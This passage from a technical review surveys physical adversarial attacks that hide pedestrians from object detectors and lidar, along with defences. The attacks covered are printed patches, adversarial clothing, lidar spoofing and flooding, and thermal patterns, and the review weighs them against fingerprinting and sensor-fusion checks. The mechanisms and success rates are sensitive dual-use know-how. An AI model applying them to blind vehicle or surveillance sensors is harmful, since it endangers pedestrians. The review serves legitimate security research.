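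E[J(h(A(P, x, t)), y)],

where h is the detector's output, y the list of correct boxes and labels, and J the loss, the measure of error that the detector's developers minimise in training. Here A places the patch at a random position. The loss rises most when the detector misses every real object, so the patch attacks all of them at once.

In tests of YOLOv3 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the patch reduced average precision (AP) across all object classes from 40.9 to 7.2 at a threshold of 0.50. Detection of people held up better than that of any other class, with an AP of 23.06. The patch also drew most of the candidate boxes towards itself.

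Lee and Kolter showed how a test on stored images can overstate an attack. DPatch, an earlier patch of this type, lowered AP to 4.88, but it contained pixel values outside the valid range for an image. When Lee and Kolter restricted it to valid colours, AP fell only to 26.8, little further than with a random image.

### Other pictures and other detectors

Researchers have tested the 2019 patch often enough to show how much its results depend on the choice of pictures. Each row below is for a test against YOLOv2, the model the patch was made for, and AP without a patch is 100.

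| Test | Pictures | AP with random noise | AP with the 2019 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | INRIA, with random changes to the patch | 94.02 | 25.53 |
| Hu and colleagues | INRIA, without such changes | 75.03 | 2.13 |
| Cao and colleagues | COCO and seven collections of driving scenes | 81.74 | 76.33 |

On the last set of pictures, the patch hides people little better than noise does. Cao and colleagues explain that attackers train patches on small pictures in which people appear large, whereas pedestrians fill only a small part of a high-resolution road scene. They padded some training pictures with empty space to imitate such scenes. The size of the patch also matters. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, AP was 1.64 with the largest patch, 36.82 at half that scale and 74.60 at a third. But at most patch sizes, Hu and colleagues had more trouble hiding people who filled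 over a fifth of the picture, so small pedestrians are not always harder to hide.

Patches lose further effectiveness when tested on a detector they weren't made for, and the size of the loss depends on which detector they were made for and which they are tested on. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* reported that patches made for YOLO worked on Faster R-CNN but not the other way round, but Thys and colleagues found that their YOLO patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) rendered people in patterned clothes against views from roadside cameras. Patches made for a transformer-based detector succeeded on YOLO models in about 74% of cases, while YOLO patches succeeded on the transformer in only 16% to 62%.

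Huang and colleagues report 4% to 30% for YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN. Elsewhere they report 79% for their YOLOv2 patch on the same detector, which is hard to reconcile with that range. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) found that patches made on larger substitute models transfer better than those made on smaller ones.

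Old patches often do little against new detectors. Huang and colleagues tested six published patches made for YOLOv2, including the 2019 one, on small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. The detectors still found 92% to 98% of the people. With Huang and colleagues' own patch, YOLOv8 found 64%, YOLOv10 found 67% and YOLOv12 found 92%.

Cao and colleagues obtained much higher success rates on recent models than Huang and colleagues did. Their patches hid at least one person in 34% to 52% of pictures on three detectors not used in training, including YOLOv8. This looser way of counting explains only part of the gap. When they counted each person separately, a T-SEA patch made for YOLOv2 still succeeded on YOLOv8 in 35% of cases, whereas in Huang and colleagues' test a T-SEA patch left fewer than 5% of people undetected. The pictures may account for much of the difference, since Cao and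 colleagues used photographs of real, often small pedestrians and Huang and colleagues used rendered figures.

Attackers can also improve transfer by making patches against a detector that resists them. Bayer, Becker and colleagues trained a detector to resist patches, then made new patches against it. On 21 other YOLO detectors, these patches generally lowered AP more than ordinary patches did.

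### Pedestrians and vehicles in one benchmark

Results vary so much with the pictures that a fair comparison of attacks needs the same scenes for all of them. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors. It uses the driving simulator CARLA to render people and vehicles with each attack's pattern under matching weather, distances and camera angles. The simulator only produced pictures, and no car reacted to them.

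Attacks on people worked less well than attacks on vehicles. Average recall fell by less than 20% for people and by up to 50% for vehicles. Lian and colleagues suggest that this is because most attacks on people use flat patches, while the stronger attacks on vehicles fit a pattern to the vehicle's whole three-dimensional surface and optimise it from many angles. If they are right, the gap reflects the methods used so far and doesn't show that people are inherently harder to hide.

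AdvTexture, which covers a whole garment, was the most effective attack on people. On Huang and colleagues' rendered people, however, it was the weakest of the optimised patterns against YOLOv2. Even in a controlled benchmark, the ranking may therefore hold only for the scenes and detectors tested.

The YOLO series, EfficientNet and RTMDet were the most resistant detectors, and high accuracy on normal pictures did not guarantee resistance. But the benchmark used existing patterns, most of which their inventors had optimised on older models. Its ranking therefore helps in judging which detectors are weaker against patterns already in circulation, but not which would best resist an attacker with access to the model. Yan and colleagues had such access to YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and cut their AP to about 7.

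Lian and colleagues also found that attacks performed worse in their benchmark than in the original papers, which they attribute to newer detectors and more demanding conditions. Tests on unrelated images also don't capture the difficulty of hiding from a car on the street, which sees the same pedestrian in many frames. Thys and colleagues' best patch reduced the detector's recall to 26%. If each frame were an independent trial, the detector would miss a person in ten consecutive frames only about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. But successive frames show the same person and patch from almost the same angle, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, and the true figure could be far higher. To measure it, researchers have to film someone carrying the patch.

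## Tests of printed patterns in front of real cameras

Printing can remove nearly all of a patch's effect. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) pasted the 2019 patch onto people in stored pictures, and YOLOv2's average precision (AP) fell from 100 to 35.2. When they printed the same patch on clothing and filmed people turning slowly in front of a camera, AP was 99.5. Ink, cloth, movement and distance change a pattern before it reaches the detector, so researchers have begun simulating these changes while they compute the pattern.

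### Ink and light

To deal with the limits of ink, Thys and colleagues penalised unprintable colours, but it is hard to choose how heavily to weight that penalty. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead fitted a quadratic formula that predicts how each digital colour will look once printed. They applied it to the pattern at every step of the search, so the search worked with colours that a camera would record.

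Attackers cope with changes in brightness, blur and viewing angle by averaging over random versions of the picture, as in tests on stored images. This method, called expectation over transformation, helps only if the random changes resemble the real ones. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a pattern work at long range by strengthening the random changes in colour and noise. Tripling the strength cut the success rate from 22% to 10%, and at ten times the original strength it was 8%.

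### Cloth that folds

The 2019 patch was on stiff cardboard, whereas a shirt wrinkles differently with every step. To model this, Xu and colleagues printed a chessboard on a T-shirt, filmed someone moving in it and matched the corners of the squares between frames. They then fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for smooth bending. It gives the sideways shift of a point (x, y) on the shirt as

Δ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r,

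where rᵢ is the distance from the point to corner i. The first three terms move, stretch or slant the pattern as a flat sheet, and the sum adds the bending. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical shift. The search for a pattern then included many such deformations.

The resulting T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 with a success rate of 57% on camera, compared with 74% in digital tests. The 2019 patch had a success rate of 18% when printed on a T-shirt. In *3D Invisible Cloak*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) simulated wrinkles, the curve of the body and objects partly covering the patch, and reported success rates of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving. YOLOv2 dates from 2017, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that a flexible garment could work.

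### Bodies that turn

When the wearer turns, the camera sees only part of the patch. Covering the shirt with copies doesn't solve this, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies. In digital tests by Hu and colleagues, random pieces of a tiled 2019 patch lowered AP only to 82.7.

One research team designed a texture that works wherever someone cuts it. They trained an image generator that treats every position alike, then searched for a unit that repeats seamlessly in both directions. During the search they tested random pieces, including some that crossed the joins between repeats. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered average precision (AP) to 36.2, almost as far as the complete 2019 patch did.

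In the physical test, three people turned in a circle two metres from a camera, once indoors and once outdoors. Against YOLOv2, the average success rate over nine confidence thresholds was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for clothing with random colours. The texture worked almost perfectly from the front and back, but less well from a distance or from the side, where less of the cloth faced the camera.

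### Patterns seen from far away

The number of pixels a pattern covers is inversely proportional to its distance. Huang and colleagues used a surveillance camera with frames 1,920 pixels wide and a horizontal field of view of 87.6°. An object W metres wide at a distance of d metres therefore covers about

1,920 × W / (2d × tan 43.8°) ≈ 1,000 × W/d

pixels. A pattern 40 cm wide covers 80 pixels at 5 metres and 13 at 30 metres. If the software shrinks the frame to 416 pixels across, a common input size for older detectors, only 17 and 3 pixels remain.

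Attackers used to simulate distance by shrinking the pattern, but Cheng and colleagues found that real distant patterns look different. Air scatters some of the pattern's light away and adds light from the sky:

observed colour = original colour × e^(−βd) + sky colour × (1 − e^(−βd)).

Here β describes how hazy the air is. If β is 0.004 per metre, as in mist, the contrast between black and white falls by 15% over 40 metres. In clear air it falls much less, so the camera probably matters more. Its optics and sensor blur the pattern, and its software sharpens the picture and adjusts the contrast. Cheng and colleagues built a simulator of these effects with only 15 adjustable values, which they fitted to photographs of printed images taken from 4 to 40 metres away. Its error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the error from simply shrinking the image rose to 0.16.

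Only coarse shapes remain visible at long range, and those that work there can spoil the attack at short range. Cheng and colleagues therefore optimised the coarse shapes mainly for long distances, then held them nearly fixed while optimising the fine detail for short ones.

A person holding the resulting patch, which was larger than an ordinary sheet of paper, evaded YOLOv5 an average of 74% of the time across seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. The rate was 22% without the simulator and the two-stage search, and 65% with the simulator alone. Worn as clothing, the pattern evaded detection 76% of the time from the front and back and 61% from the side, compared with 37% and 46% for a version of the 2022 repeating texture.

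The patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded in 49% of cases on YOLOv8 and 26% on Faster R-CNN. But a patch made using two versions of another detector, Mask R-CNN, succeeded in 75% to 87% of cases on five detectors that Cheng and colleagues had not used to make it, including 80% on YOLOv8. This is strong evidence that printed patterns can work on detectors they were not made for, although all of these detectors are public models, not a carmaker's own software.

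Cheng and colleagues also point out that some patterns contain human-like shapes, and the detector may draw a small "person" box around one of them. As in tests on stored images, this counts toward the success rate as a failure to detect the person, although a car might still brake in response to the box.

### Rendering the whole person

Newer attacks put the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. The rendering software can calculate how changing the colour of one point on the cloth would affect each pixel of the picture. The attacker combines this with the detector's gradient to work out how to recolour the cloth. In *AdvTiles* (2026), Wang, Long and colleagues rendered camouflage clothing at different angles and distances in sun, rain, dusk and darkness. They reported an average success rate of 86.2% on rendered pictures, then had the clothing made and tested it in the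 real world.

Huang and colleagues went further by making the model walk, run and swing its arms. Their method, AdvSerial, also adds a penalty when the detector finds the person again after missing them in consecutive frames, and the penalty grows with the number of frames missed. In an ablation on YOLOv5, this penalty alone raised the success rate modestly, from 82.75% to 85.41%.

### Driving up to a pedestrian

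In August 2025, Cao and colleagues published a test that more closely resembles an encounter on the road. One person stood still, facing a car, with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest. A phone inside the car filmed at 30 frames per second as the car approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h.

With blank paper, YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector from 2020, found the person with a confidence above 0.9. With the new patch, the detector missed the person continuously for 69 frames, or 2.30 seconds, from about 4 metres away until the car reached them. The longest gap in detection was 0.40 seconds with the 2019 patch, 0.30 seconds with T-SEA and 0.17 seconds with a natural-looking patch from 2021.

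The blank sheet shows that covering part of the body was not enough to hide the person. But the gap in detection lasted so long largely because the car was slow. A car travels about 4.5 metres in 2.30 seconds at 7 km/h, but would cover the same stretch in 0.4 seconds at 40 km/h. At the higher speed, it would also need nearly 8 metres to stop if it braked at 8 metres per second squared, so it would have to start braking before the gap began.

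Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they think missed detections farther away are unlikely to be dangerous. That is reasonable for a car at walking pace, but a faster car has to detect the person earlier. In the slow test, the detector lost the person for at most 2.30 seconds at a time during the approach, so it must have found them at least once shortly before that gap. A car at 7 km/h could still have stopped from there, but whether it would have depends on the tracker and planner, which the test did not include.

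### Cameras above the street

In the AdvSerial trial of July 2026, Huang and colleagues mounted a surveillance camera 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors. The patterned clothing lowered YOLOv5's mean confidence that a person was present from 84.30% to 39.38%. Confidence fell below the 50% threshold in 392 of 525 frames, a success rate of 74.8%. This was a white-box attack, because Huang and colleagues had computed the pattern using the same version of YOLOv5.

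The result depended heavily on what the wearer was doing. The table below gives the share of frames in which the detector still found the person. With ordinary clothing, the share was 100% for every movement.

| Movement | 2022 repeating texture | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Running | 48.9% | 15.8% |
| Swinging the arms | 61.3% | 29.3% |
| Walking | 53.3% | 35.6% |

The two patterns worked equally well on someone standing still, so AdvSerial did better only when the person moved. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker results for walking and arm-swinging to limbs covering parts of the pattern. But runners also swing their arms, and the detector found them less than half as often as it found walkers. The trial had only ten videos, so chance may account for part of the difference.

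In simulation, AdvSerial succeeded in at least 95% of frames showing the wearer from behind, but in real footage its success against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 fell close to zero from a few angles behind the wearer.

Longer gaps in detection affect some trackers more than others. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the longest period for which the tracker lost a person rose from 10 frames to 74 with DeepSORT, which relies on the detector's boxes. With SiamRPN++, which follows a person's appearance without a detector, it rose only from 6 frames to 8.

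### People, frames and encounters

The trials are small, and most used detectors that were already several years old.

| Trial | Detector | People and places | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | YOLOv2 (2017) | 3 people, 2 places | T-shirt succeeded in 77% of 192 frames, averaged over thresholds |
| Cheng and colleagues | YOLOv5 (2020) | 3 people, 3 places | Patch succeeded in 74% of about 630 pictures |
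| Cao and colleagues | YOLOv4-tiny (2020) | 1 person, 1 road | Longest gap was 69 frames |
| Huang and colleagues | YOLOv5 (2020) | 10 videos, indoors and outdoors | Clothing succeeded in 74.8% of 525 frames |

The number of frames makes these results look more precise than they are. If the 192 frames in the 2022 trial were independent, the margin of error on a success rate of 77% would be about 6 percentage points. But they came from six videos of three people. If all the frames in a video succeeded or failed together, there would be only six observations and the margin would be about 34 points. The actual margin is between these two figures, since each video shows the wearer from many angles.

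The samples are also narrow. Participants were 21 to 26 years old in the 2022 trial and 25 to 55 in the 2024 trial, so neither included children. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), which extends the attack to thermal cameras, had five volunteers.

Most trials, including those of the printed camouflage in *VFACamou* (2026), count success per frame, which can overstate how useful an attack would be to someone hiding from a camera. AdvSerial hid a standing person in 91% of frames, but at 25 frames per second the remaining 9% amount to about two detections every second. A walking person would be detected about nine times a second on average. A system that raises an alarm at the first detection would soon do so in both cases. A tracker that waits for several detections in a row might not, so the order of the missed frames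 matters as much as their number. The drive-up test was more informative here because it measured the longest gap.

### Current detectors and vision-language models

Adversarial clothes can often succeed against an old detector even when its owner has added defences. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported that one set of clothes succeeded in 96.06% of cases against an undefended Faster R-CNN, a detector about a decade old, and in more than 64.84% against each of nine defended versions.

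Much of the evidence on newer detectors still comes from rendered or stored pictures. Huang and colleagues used detectors from 2016 to 2020 in their camera tests and tried newer YOLO models only on rendered people. Wang and colleagues included YOLOv13 and YOLO26 among their ten targets.

None of those ten targets is an open-vocabulary detector, which detects whatever object a written prompt names. Cao, Cheng, Huang and their colleagues did not test one either, or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in words. Their success rates therefore can't be assumed to apply to either kind of system. An attacker with such a model's parameters could use its gradients to design a pattern, as with any other network, but would still have to show that the pattern works when someone wears it in front of a camera.

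## Tests on lidar, thermal cameras and combined sensors

A printed pattern does little to a lidar, which measures distances instead of colours. Attackers have hidden people from lidar by deleting the distance measurements that show them, before any model receives the data.

### How a lidar builds a point cloud

A lidar fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. The distance to whatever reflected the pulse is

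d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and echo, halved because the light travels there and back. The echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds. Each distance, combined with the direction of the pulse, gives one point in space, and thousands of pulses give a point cloud. According to Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, many detectors group the points into small cells and summarise each cell by values such as the average height and density of its points. A neural network uses these summaries to draw three-dimensional boxes with confidence scores.

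A lidar records few points from a person. The Velodyne VLP-16, an older model used in most early attack research, scans 16 lines about 2° apart and measures every 0.2° along each line. It records about 70 points from a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall at 10 metres, and fewer than 20 at 20 metres.

Better training might help a network find a person despite an adversarial patch, because the picture still shows most of the person, but it can't restore lidar points that an attacker has deleted. To delete points, the attacker doesn't need the detector's gradients or a substitute model, but does need equipment at the scene and has to hit a small sensor that may be moving. The software can't treat every missing echo as a sign of attack, because open sky returns no echo either.

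### Deleting a person with fake echoes

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, exploited two ordinary features of lidar systems. (This is a different Cao from the one whose team drove a car towards a pedestrian wearing a sheet of paper.) When one pulse produces several echoes, a lidar normally keeps only the strongest. The system also discards echoes from very close to the sensor, since many of them come from rain or the car's own roof. The attack sends laser pulses that imitate strong echoes from inside this discarded zone. The lidar keeps the fake echo instead of the pedestrian's, and a filter then discards the fake, leaving no data in that direction.

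Cao and colleagues first simulated the deletion on recordings from a real car, using 100 pedestrians whom a detector had found with high confidence. They widened the deleted slice of the view one degree at a time. Confidence fell below the threshold at 3° for the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, and at 2° for the PointPillars network. Autoware, an open driving system that groups neighbouring points into clusters, lost the whole pedestrian at 8°. The two networks therefore failed while some of the person's points remained. In an indoor test on a real VLP-16, the attack could reliably clear a slice of about 45°.

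In an outdoor test, a pedestrian crossed in front of a stationary car, 4 metres from its lidar, and all the pedestrian's points within the attacked region disappeared. In a test with a moving car, the target was a traffic cone, which the car approached from 5 metres away at about 5 km/h. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time. A similar test used a real pedestrian, but the lidar was mounted on a robot moving at 0.1 metres per second. These trials show that the attack can follow a slowly moving sensor, which is much easier than following a car in traffic.

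Two existing defences failed. CARLO, which looks for fake objects and deletes them, made hiding slightly easier because it sometimes misclassified the pedestrian's few remaining points as a fake object. The attacker had to clear an average of 2.7° with CARLO and 3.34° without it. The other defence searches for objects inside the "shadows" where a lidar gets no echoes, and it detected none of the attacks because no points from the objects remained.

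Cao and colleagues proposed two replacements. One compares the shadows in the point cloud with those that the detected objects should cast, and treats a large unexplained shadow as a sign that an object has been deleted. It caught 91.2% of attacks but raised false alarms in 17.5% of normal scenes, which would be nearly two per second at ten scans a second.

The other check looks for any empty slice wider than 1°. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 attacked scans from a real lidar, with false alarms in 0.02% of normal scenes. If scans were independent, that rate would still mean a false alarm about every eight minutes, so a car could not brake hard at each one. The check also works only if the attack leaves a clean gap.

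### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

To place a fake echo at a chosen distance, the attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. Many newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses. Some instead send pulses in pairs and accept an echo only if its two pulses are the expected interval apart, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers added these features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also make this attack harder.

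Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine lidars. In their comparison, the attack by Cao and colleagues worked on both first-generation models but on none of the five newer ones. A cruder attack, which floods the lidar with pulses, did better. The pulses drown out the real echoes and scatter the points to random distances, so the attacker doesn't need to know when the lidar fires. Within the attacked area, this removed 80% of points on one lidar with random timing and 91% on another, but only 2% on the Hesai XT32, which uses a fingerprint.

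In simulated driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car, flooding that began at least 18 metres away caused a collision in all ten trials on several lidars. No collisions occurred with the XT32 at any distance, although the detector alone missed the car in up to 32% of cases. Sato and colleagues suggest that the tracker compensated for these misses.

Randomising the timing of lidar pulses works better against attacks that create fake objects than against attacks that hide real ones. To fake a car, an attacker must place many points roughly where a real car's would be, but hiding an object only requires moving its points somewhere else. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which injects fake points to mislead a vehicle about its own position, still recommends randomised pulses as an effective defence.

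A detector's training data also affect how it can be fooled. Sato and colleagues found that networks trained on two of the five datasets could detect a vehicle from as few as 10 points, which made real vehicles hard to hide from them but fake ones easy to insert. Setting a confidence threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

### At road speed

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a private road. A pedestrian stood 2 metres beside the lane while a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 km/h. Roadside equipment tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away. The table gives the share of cases at 60 km/h in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The figures without an attack come from separate runs.

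| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, normal | Hesai AT128, attacked | Hesai AT128, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The Horizon lidar randomizes its timing but has no fingerprint. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop, not counting reaction time, so the attack usually hid the pedestrian until a car relying on this lidar could no longer stop in time.

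The AT128 does have a fingerprint, so the researchers used a stronger attack that concentrates its pulses on the moments when the lidar is scanning the target, which requires some knowledge of how the lidar scans. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack, so the 50% miss rate there is no evidence that the attack had any effect. Indoors, with a stationary lidar, the same method removed 100% of the points in the attacked area on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32. A fingerprint based on timing alone can therefore fail, but the road test gives little evidence of whether the attack would still hide someone at the distance where a car must brake.

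A further test used a small self-driving research vehicle running Autoware, with a first-generation lidar. It normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but during the flooding attack it hit the car at about 5 km/h. The vehicle detected obstacles by lidar alone, so the crash shows what can happen when there is no second sensor to check the lidar against.

### Better fingerprints and lost scenes

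More pulses would improve the fingerprint, but eye safety limits the total laser power. Sato and colleagues (2023) estimate that dividing the power among N pulses cuts the range to about 1/√N of its original value. Four pulses would reduce a range of 200 metres to about 100.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, keep two pulses and vary their relative strength as well as the interval. The lidar accepts an echo only if

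|measured interval − sent interval| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε,

where the ratio is the strength of the first pulse divided by that of the second, and τ and ε are small tolerances. Distance weakens both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the trip. If a fake pair had a 50% chance of matching the interval and an independent 10% chance of matching the ratio, it would pass only 5% of the time.

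With a pedestrian 40 metres away, this check preserved 73% of measurements during flooding, and none survived without it. But the researchers applied it afterwards to data from two separate indoor scans, so they have not yet shown that it works in real time. They also tested it only against the original flooding attack, which the XT32's simpler fingerprint had already largely withstood. Testing it against the stronger attack from the 2025 road trials would be more important.

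Detecting a flood is easier than recovering the scene behind it. Sato and colleagues expect software to recognise the unusually random pattern of points. The detector in *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) looks for the attack's frequency signature in the raw timing data, according to Nonaka and colleagues. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) points out that the attacked point cloud is close to random noise, with no structure from which to rebuild the scene. It therefore proposes reconstructing the scene from the full signal at the receiver, before the lidar reduces it to points. Without such a method, a car can detect the attack but still be unable to tell whether anyone is ahead.

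### Mirrors and tape

An attacker can also misdirect a lidar's own light. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) do this with mirrors, which need no electronics and no knowledge of the lidar's timing. A flat mirror reflects the pulse away at an angle, so the lidar may receive no echo from the mirror and may place the next object the pulse hits in the wrong position. Random timing and fingerprints don't prevent this, because the echo comes from the lidar's own pulse.

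In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a perspective-shift attack on both lidar and cameras. According to Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, the attacker has to stick a specific tape over the sensor. Judging by the attack's name, the tape probably changes the direction from which light seems to arrive. The system could then still detect a pedestrian with high confidence but place them beside the car's path. Laskov reports no success rates. Unlike an attacker with a laser at the roadside, this attacker has to touch the vehicle, and a check of the sensors before each trip might reveal the tape.

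### Thermal and near-infrared cameras

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that surfaces give off, so ordinary printed colours barely affect it. The power a surface radiates per square metre is

P = ε × σ × T⁴,

where T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant and ε, between 0 and 1, describes how well the material radiates. Clothing at 30 °C radiates about 31% more than a wall of similar material at 10 °C, which is why people stand out at night. If insulation lowers the outer surface of the clothing to 15 °C, the difference shrinks to about 7%.

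Hiding attacks on thermal detectors use warm and cool areas instead of light and dark ones. The attacker can use the detector's gradient to optimise how these areas are arranged, as with a printed patch. The pattern is harder to control, though, because heat spreads through cloth and the contrast changes with wind, exercise and background temperature.

Near-infrared cameras, which are common in night surveillance, record reflected light as ordinary cameras do, but just beyond the red end of the visible range. The light often comes from the camera's own lamp. Two dyes that look different to people may reflect this light equally well, so a pattern that works by day can look like a plain surface to the camera at night.

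Some systems combine a visible and a thermal camera, so a single garment has to hide its wearer from both. An insulating layer on top of a printed pattern may spoil its colours. The visible-thermal clothing from the 2026 study avoids this by keeping the visible and thermal patterns on separate parts of the cloth. This leaves less area for each pattern, which probably weakens both. Still, the garment undermines the idea that a thermal camera is a safe backup for a visible one, because both cameras record the same clothes and the person hiding chooses them.

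### How fusion combines evidence

A common reply to these attacks is that a car has several sensors and nobody can fool them all. Guesmi and Shafique explain that combining the sensors' data, called sensor fusion, relies on the assumption that at least one sensor is reliable under most conditions. Some systems combine the data inside a neural network, while others apply fixed rules to each sensor's detections.

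The rule for combining detections strongly affects how many pedestrians a system misses. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians, independently of each other. A system that accepts a detection from either sensor misses 1%. A system that needs both to agree misses 19%, but it brakes for fewer false detections. If an attacker then blinds the lidar completely, the first system misses 10% of pedestrians and the second misses all of them.

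A system that weighs probabilities can fail in a similar way if it treats deleted lidar data as evidence of an empty road. Suppose the camera's output is 20 times as likely when a person is present as when nobody is, and an empty lidar reading is 100 times as likely when nobody is present. If the system starts from even odds and treats the two sensors as independent, it calculates odds of 20/100 = 0.2 that someone is there, a probability of 0.17. If it detected the attack and ignored the lidar reading, the odds would be 20, a probability of 0.95.

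Cao and colleagues tested three fusion systems on their 100 recorded pedestrians by deleting lidar points and leaving the camera images unchanged. The table shows the share of pedestrians each system detected.

| Deleted slice | Frustum-ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 80% | 63% |
| 2° | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 4° | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 8° | 4% | 3% | 0% |

Autoware's fusion confirms an obstacle only if the camera and lidar detections overlap by at least half, so it cannot confirm one that lidar misses. Frustum-ConvNet uses the camera to choose a region but needs lidar points to place a box there, and AVOD merges camera and lidar data inside the network. The test required an accurate three-dimensional box, which is hard to draw from a camera image alone. A system that braked for an approximate camera detection might have done better.

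*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors, and concluded that lidar was the critical component to protect. A shirt that hides its wearer from a camera is therefore a much smaller threat to a car that also has lidar. The review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how deleting lidar points can lead to a collision if, among other conditions, lidar dominates the fusion. Combining sensors therefore protects against an attack on a sensor with little influence, but fails when the attack targets the sensor the system relies on most.

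Extra lidars do not necessarily help. In the 2025 study, Sato and colleagues note that an attacker could use several devices at once, and that cars with several lidars probably scan each area with only one to avoid interference.

Some vehicles also exchange sensor data with nearby cars, which adds viewpoints but lets a dishonest participant send altered data. *From Threat to Trust* describes an attack that removed objects with 99% success while changing the data by less than 1%. The attack exploited how the network weights each car's data. A defence that adjusts those weights by how trustworthy each car seems stopped about 95% of attacks on chosen objects.

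### When disagreement can serve as an alarm

If the camera detects a person where the lidar finds nothing, the disagreement is a warning sign. *What Would Trojans Do?* proposes a monitor that estimates how likely such a disagreement would be without an attack. This could expose an attack that only deletes the person from the lidar data, since the person remains in the camera image.

An alarm triggered by disagreement between sensors fails if the attacker keeps them in agreement. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the frustum attack, which injects fake lidar points that are consistent with the camera image. A camera measures an object's direction much better than its distance, so points at several distances along the same line of sight can fit the same bounding box in the image. The attack compromised both lidar-only and fusion systems,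 and three specialised defences, including CARLO, failed to detect it.

An attacker can also fake camera and lidar evidence together. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) simulated an appearing attack in which an infrared projection aimed at the camera and matching lidar points made both sensors detect the same phantom object. To hide a real person in the same way, an attacker would have to suppress her in the camera image and delete her from the point cloud at the same time, which is considerably harder when she is not cooperating.

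Even without an attack, Autoware's fusion failed to confirm 37% of the pedestrians in the test by Cao and colleagues, so a monitor that reacted to every mismatch between sensors would often raise false alarms. Waiting for several mismatches in a row would reduce these. If the sensors disagreed by chance in 10% of scans, independently each time, five consecutive disagreements would occur about once every three hours at ten scans a second. Real disagreements tend to last longer than that model assumes, for instance when a hedge hides someone from one sensor, so false alarms would be more frequent. Waiting for five scans would also delay the alarm by half a second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels about 8 metres.

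The car then has to act without knowing which sensor is wrong. Sato and colleagues call the right response an open problem but suggest that slowing down would often help, as it does for human drivers who are unsure what is ahead. Emergency braking based on an independent sensor could be another safeguard. However, an attacker who can trigger the alarm could exploit either response to slow traffic at will. The 2026 review of 48 studies found few defences that check whether sensors agree and little real-world testing, so there is little data on how often such an alarm would save a pedestrian.

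## Tests on estimates of distance, risk and value

A car can detect a person correctly and still hit her if a later estimate places her too far away or rates the situation as safe. Researchers have attacked distance estimates, the judgments of vision-language models and the value estimate of a game-playing program, but these attacks have seldom targeted pedestrians.

### How stripes confuse stereo vision

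A stereo camera is a pair of cameras mounted side by side. A point in the scene appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift between them, called the disparity, is larger for nearer points. The distance is

Z = f × B / D,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing between the cameras and D the disparity in pixels. The software finds D by trying many shifts and keeping the one at which the images match best. *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out why repetition causes trouble here. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, a shift of D + s or D − s matches about as well as D itself, and the software may settle on the wrong one.

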